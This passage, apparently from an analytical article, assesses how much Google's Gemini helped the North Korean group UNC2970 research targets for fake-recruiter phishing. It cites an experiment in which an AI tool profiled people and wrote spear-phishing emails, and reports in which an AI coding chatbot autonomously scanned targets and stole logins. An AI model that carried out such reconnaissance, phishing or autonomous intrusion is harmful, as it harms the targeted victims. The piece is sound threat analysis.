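UNC2970's research may be connected to the Operation Dream Job attacks that Check Point reported in August 2026. The timing is consistent with a link, since Google's report covers the last quarter of 2025 and the attacks had been active since early 2026. The group had also researched defense and cybersecurity companies, and the attackers posed as the defense company Lockheed Martin and the cybersecurity company Enveil.

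But the 2026 attacks would probably have happened without Gemini. Security companies had reported similar North Korean campaigns in 2022, 2024 and 2025. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), a monthly summary from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, describes Lazarus as having "continued" the operation.

The employers' names are not much better as evidence. Lockheed Martin is an obvious choice for a fake job in the arms industry, and the group had used the name "BAE" for a lure by 2024. Enveil is less obvious, so a question about it in UNC2970's prompts would be stronger evidence. But Google says only that the group looked up "major" companies, which describes Lockheed Martin far better than Enveil.

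The campaign's new features did not depend on this kind of research either. TechRadar lists a zero-day, a new backdoor and advanced relays, none of which required knowing engineers' salaries. UNC2970 did need believable job descriptions, but it could already make those by editing real advertisements.

UNC2970 may not have carried out the attacks. If it did, Gemini may have helped. Google could check by comparing the group's prompts with the fake job postings, but it has not published such a comparison.

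### What an experiment can tell

Controlled experiments can measure whether people fall for messages that an AI model has researched and written. Google's reports do not measure this. An early experiment is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Spear phishing means phishing aimed at a particular person.

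The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in the email they received. The first group got generic phishing emails, and 12% clicked. Human experts wrote personalized emails for the second group, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an automated tool built on AI models searched for public information about each person and wrote the email by itself. The click rate was also 54%. A human helped the AI with the fourth group's emails, and 56% clicked.

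The tool produced accurate and useful research on 88% of the participants and inaccurate profiles of only 4%. This part of the experiment is the closest to what UNC2970 did with Gemini, although the tool profiled individuals and Google mentions only research on companies, job roles and salaries.

The groups averaged about 25 people, so each percentage could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. The gap between generic and personalized emails is still large enough to be convincing, but the experiment was too small to establish that the AI was exactly as good as the experts. Today's models are also far more capable than those of 2024.

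The results suggest that personalization matters a great deal, and that AI can do it about as well as a skilled person. A criminal who used to send generic emails could therefore trick several times as many victims by using AI. But UNC2970's members already tailored their offers by hand, so if the experiment is a guide, switching to AI would save them work without making many more people respond.

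UNC2970 also needs much more from its victims than a click. They have to talk to a stranger, accept a file and open it with an unfamiliar program. An experiment in which people receive a single email can't show whether better research would get them to do all of this.

### How much time research takes

The value of faster research depends on how much of the attack's work is research. Suppose a hacker spends 5 hours studying a company and a job, and another 20 hours on the rest of the attack, mostly chatting with the victim while posing as a recruiter. If Gemini cuts the research to 1 hour, the total falls from 25 hours to 21, and the hacker can approach about 19% more people in the same time. Even if the research took no time, the gain would be only 25%.

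A criminal might also do 5 hours of research but spend only half an hour writing one email. The same help from Gemini would cut the work from 5.5 hours to 1.5, so the criminal could reach more than three and a half times as many people in the same time.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out any improvement in quality. A well-chosen salary might draw a reply from someone who would otherwise have ignored the message. A hacker who has learned what radar engineers earn at one company can also reuse the figure for every radar engineer there, which makes research an even smaller share of the work for each victim.

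If AI took over the conversation and cut those 20 hours to 5, and the research still took 1 hour, the hacker could approach more than four times as many people as before. Google has described attackers in general using AI this way but has not reported UNC2970 doing so.

### What Google reported later

Google's descriptions of AI-assisted hacking became more alarming during 2026. In May, its Threat Intelligence Group described a shift toward "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. It said attackers now used AI models for reconnaissance that once took significant manual effort, such as mapping large companies' departments and their relationships with outside firms. According to Google, this lets attackers tailor lures to people with administrator rights or access to sensitive data. That would suit UNC2970 well, but Google did not name the groups involved or say how much effort they saved.

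The same report covers APT45, another North Korean group, which sent thousands of repetitive prompts to have the model analyze known software flaws one after another and check code that exploits them. Google judged that the resulting collection of attack methods would be impractical to manage without AI. It made no comparable judgment about UNC2970, whose questions a person could answer with a search engine and some time.

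Microsoft, working with OpenAI, had earlier seen a North Korean group it calls Emerald Sleet use AI models to research publicly reported software flaws, including one in a Windows support tool. APT45's use stands out for its scale and automation. If UNC2970 had automated its research in the same way, it could have profiled hundreds of suppliers instead of a few, but Google has not described any such automation.

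Google's next report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, published on 8 September 2026, describes a criminal operation that stole large numbers of login details in less than six hours. The attackers gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), the chatbot then scanned for targets, fixed problems and switched between internet addresses with little human input.

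There is now a number, but neither Mitchell nor SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) estimates how long the same operation would have taken without AI. Attackers can also steal logins more quickly than drone designs, because they don't have to win anyone's trust to get them.

Neither article mentions UNC2970 or fake recruiters. SecurityWeek names only one North Korean group, Midnight Neptune, which increasingly uses AI throughout its work to steal cryptocurrency. The group, formerly called UNC1069, asked Gemini to write lures in 2025. SecurityWeek also describes a Chinese group, Basin Castle, that used AI models to profile high-value targets, write and translate lures, create malicious software and solve problems after breaking in. Basin Castle's profiling resembles UNC2970's, but the group also used AI for the rest of the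 attack.

Google could report further activity by the people behind UNC2970 under either that name or Hermit Neptune. In July 2026 it renamed many of the groups it tracks, and Temp.Hermit, which Mandiant had suspected was the same group as UNC2970, became Hermit Neptune. Google still uses UNC numbers for clusters in the early stages of investigation.

In the title of a report published on 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that AI-driven attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". In the accompanying announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google says attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks. Google's February statement about breakthrough capabilities is therefore a poor guide to what hackers can do with AI now, but it still applies to the period when UNC2970 did its research.

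Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (October 2026) describes North Korean groups as expanding their use of AI to varying degrees. APT45's or Midnight Neptune's use of AI is therefore not a reliable sign of how UNC2970 uses it.

### Reasons for alarm and for calm

The best argument for alarm is that the need to research targets helped limit how many people a careful attacker could deceive. Heiding and colleagues found that AI could research individual targets with few mistakes, and the UNC6418 case shows that hackers act on what they look up. ITPro's *Is your new hire an AI clone?* quotes a Microsoft warning that attackers use AI to "shortcut the reconnaissance process" behind personas made for specific jobs. Microsoft was writing about North Koreans who pose as applicants, but fake recruiters need much the same knowledge.

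AI may also help North Korean hackers more than others, because few of them know Western workplaces firsthand. A model can explain in a minute what a job involves and what would make an offer look odd, whereas a search might lead them to five websites, some in a language they read poorly.

One argument against alarm is that UNC2970's known questions to Gemini were about public facts. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers most commonly use AI models in much the same way as ordinary users. Copying a real job advertisement, as UNC2970 had done by mid-2024, takes a few minutes with or without AI.

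The published evidence suggests that Gemini helped UNC2970 only a little. It probably saved the group some hours of reading and may have made a few fake job offers more believable. The most worrying examples from 2026 involve hackers who had AI do much more of the work, such as analyzing one software flaw after another or running a whole theft. UNC2970 would gain far more from an AI that could play the recruiter through a long conversation than from one that looks up salaries.
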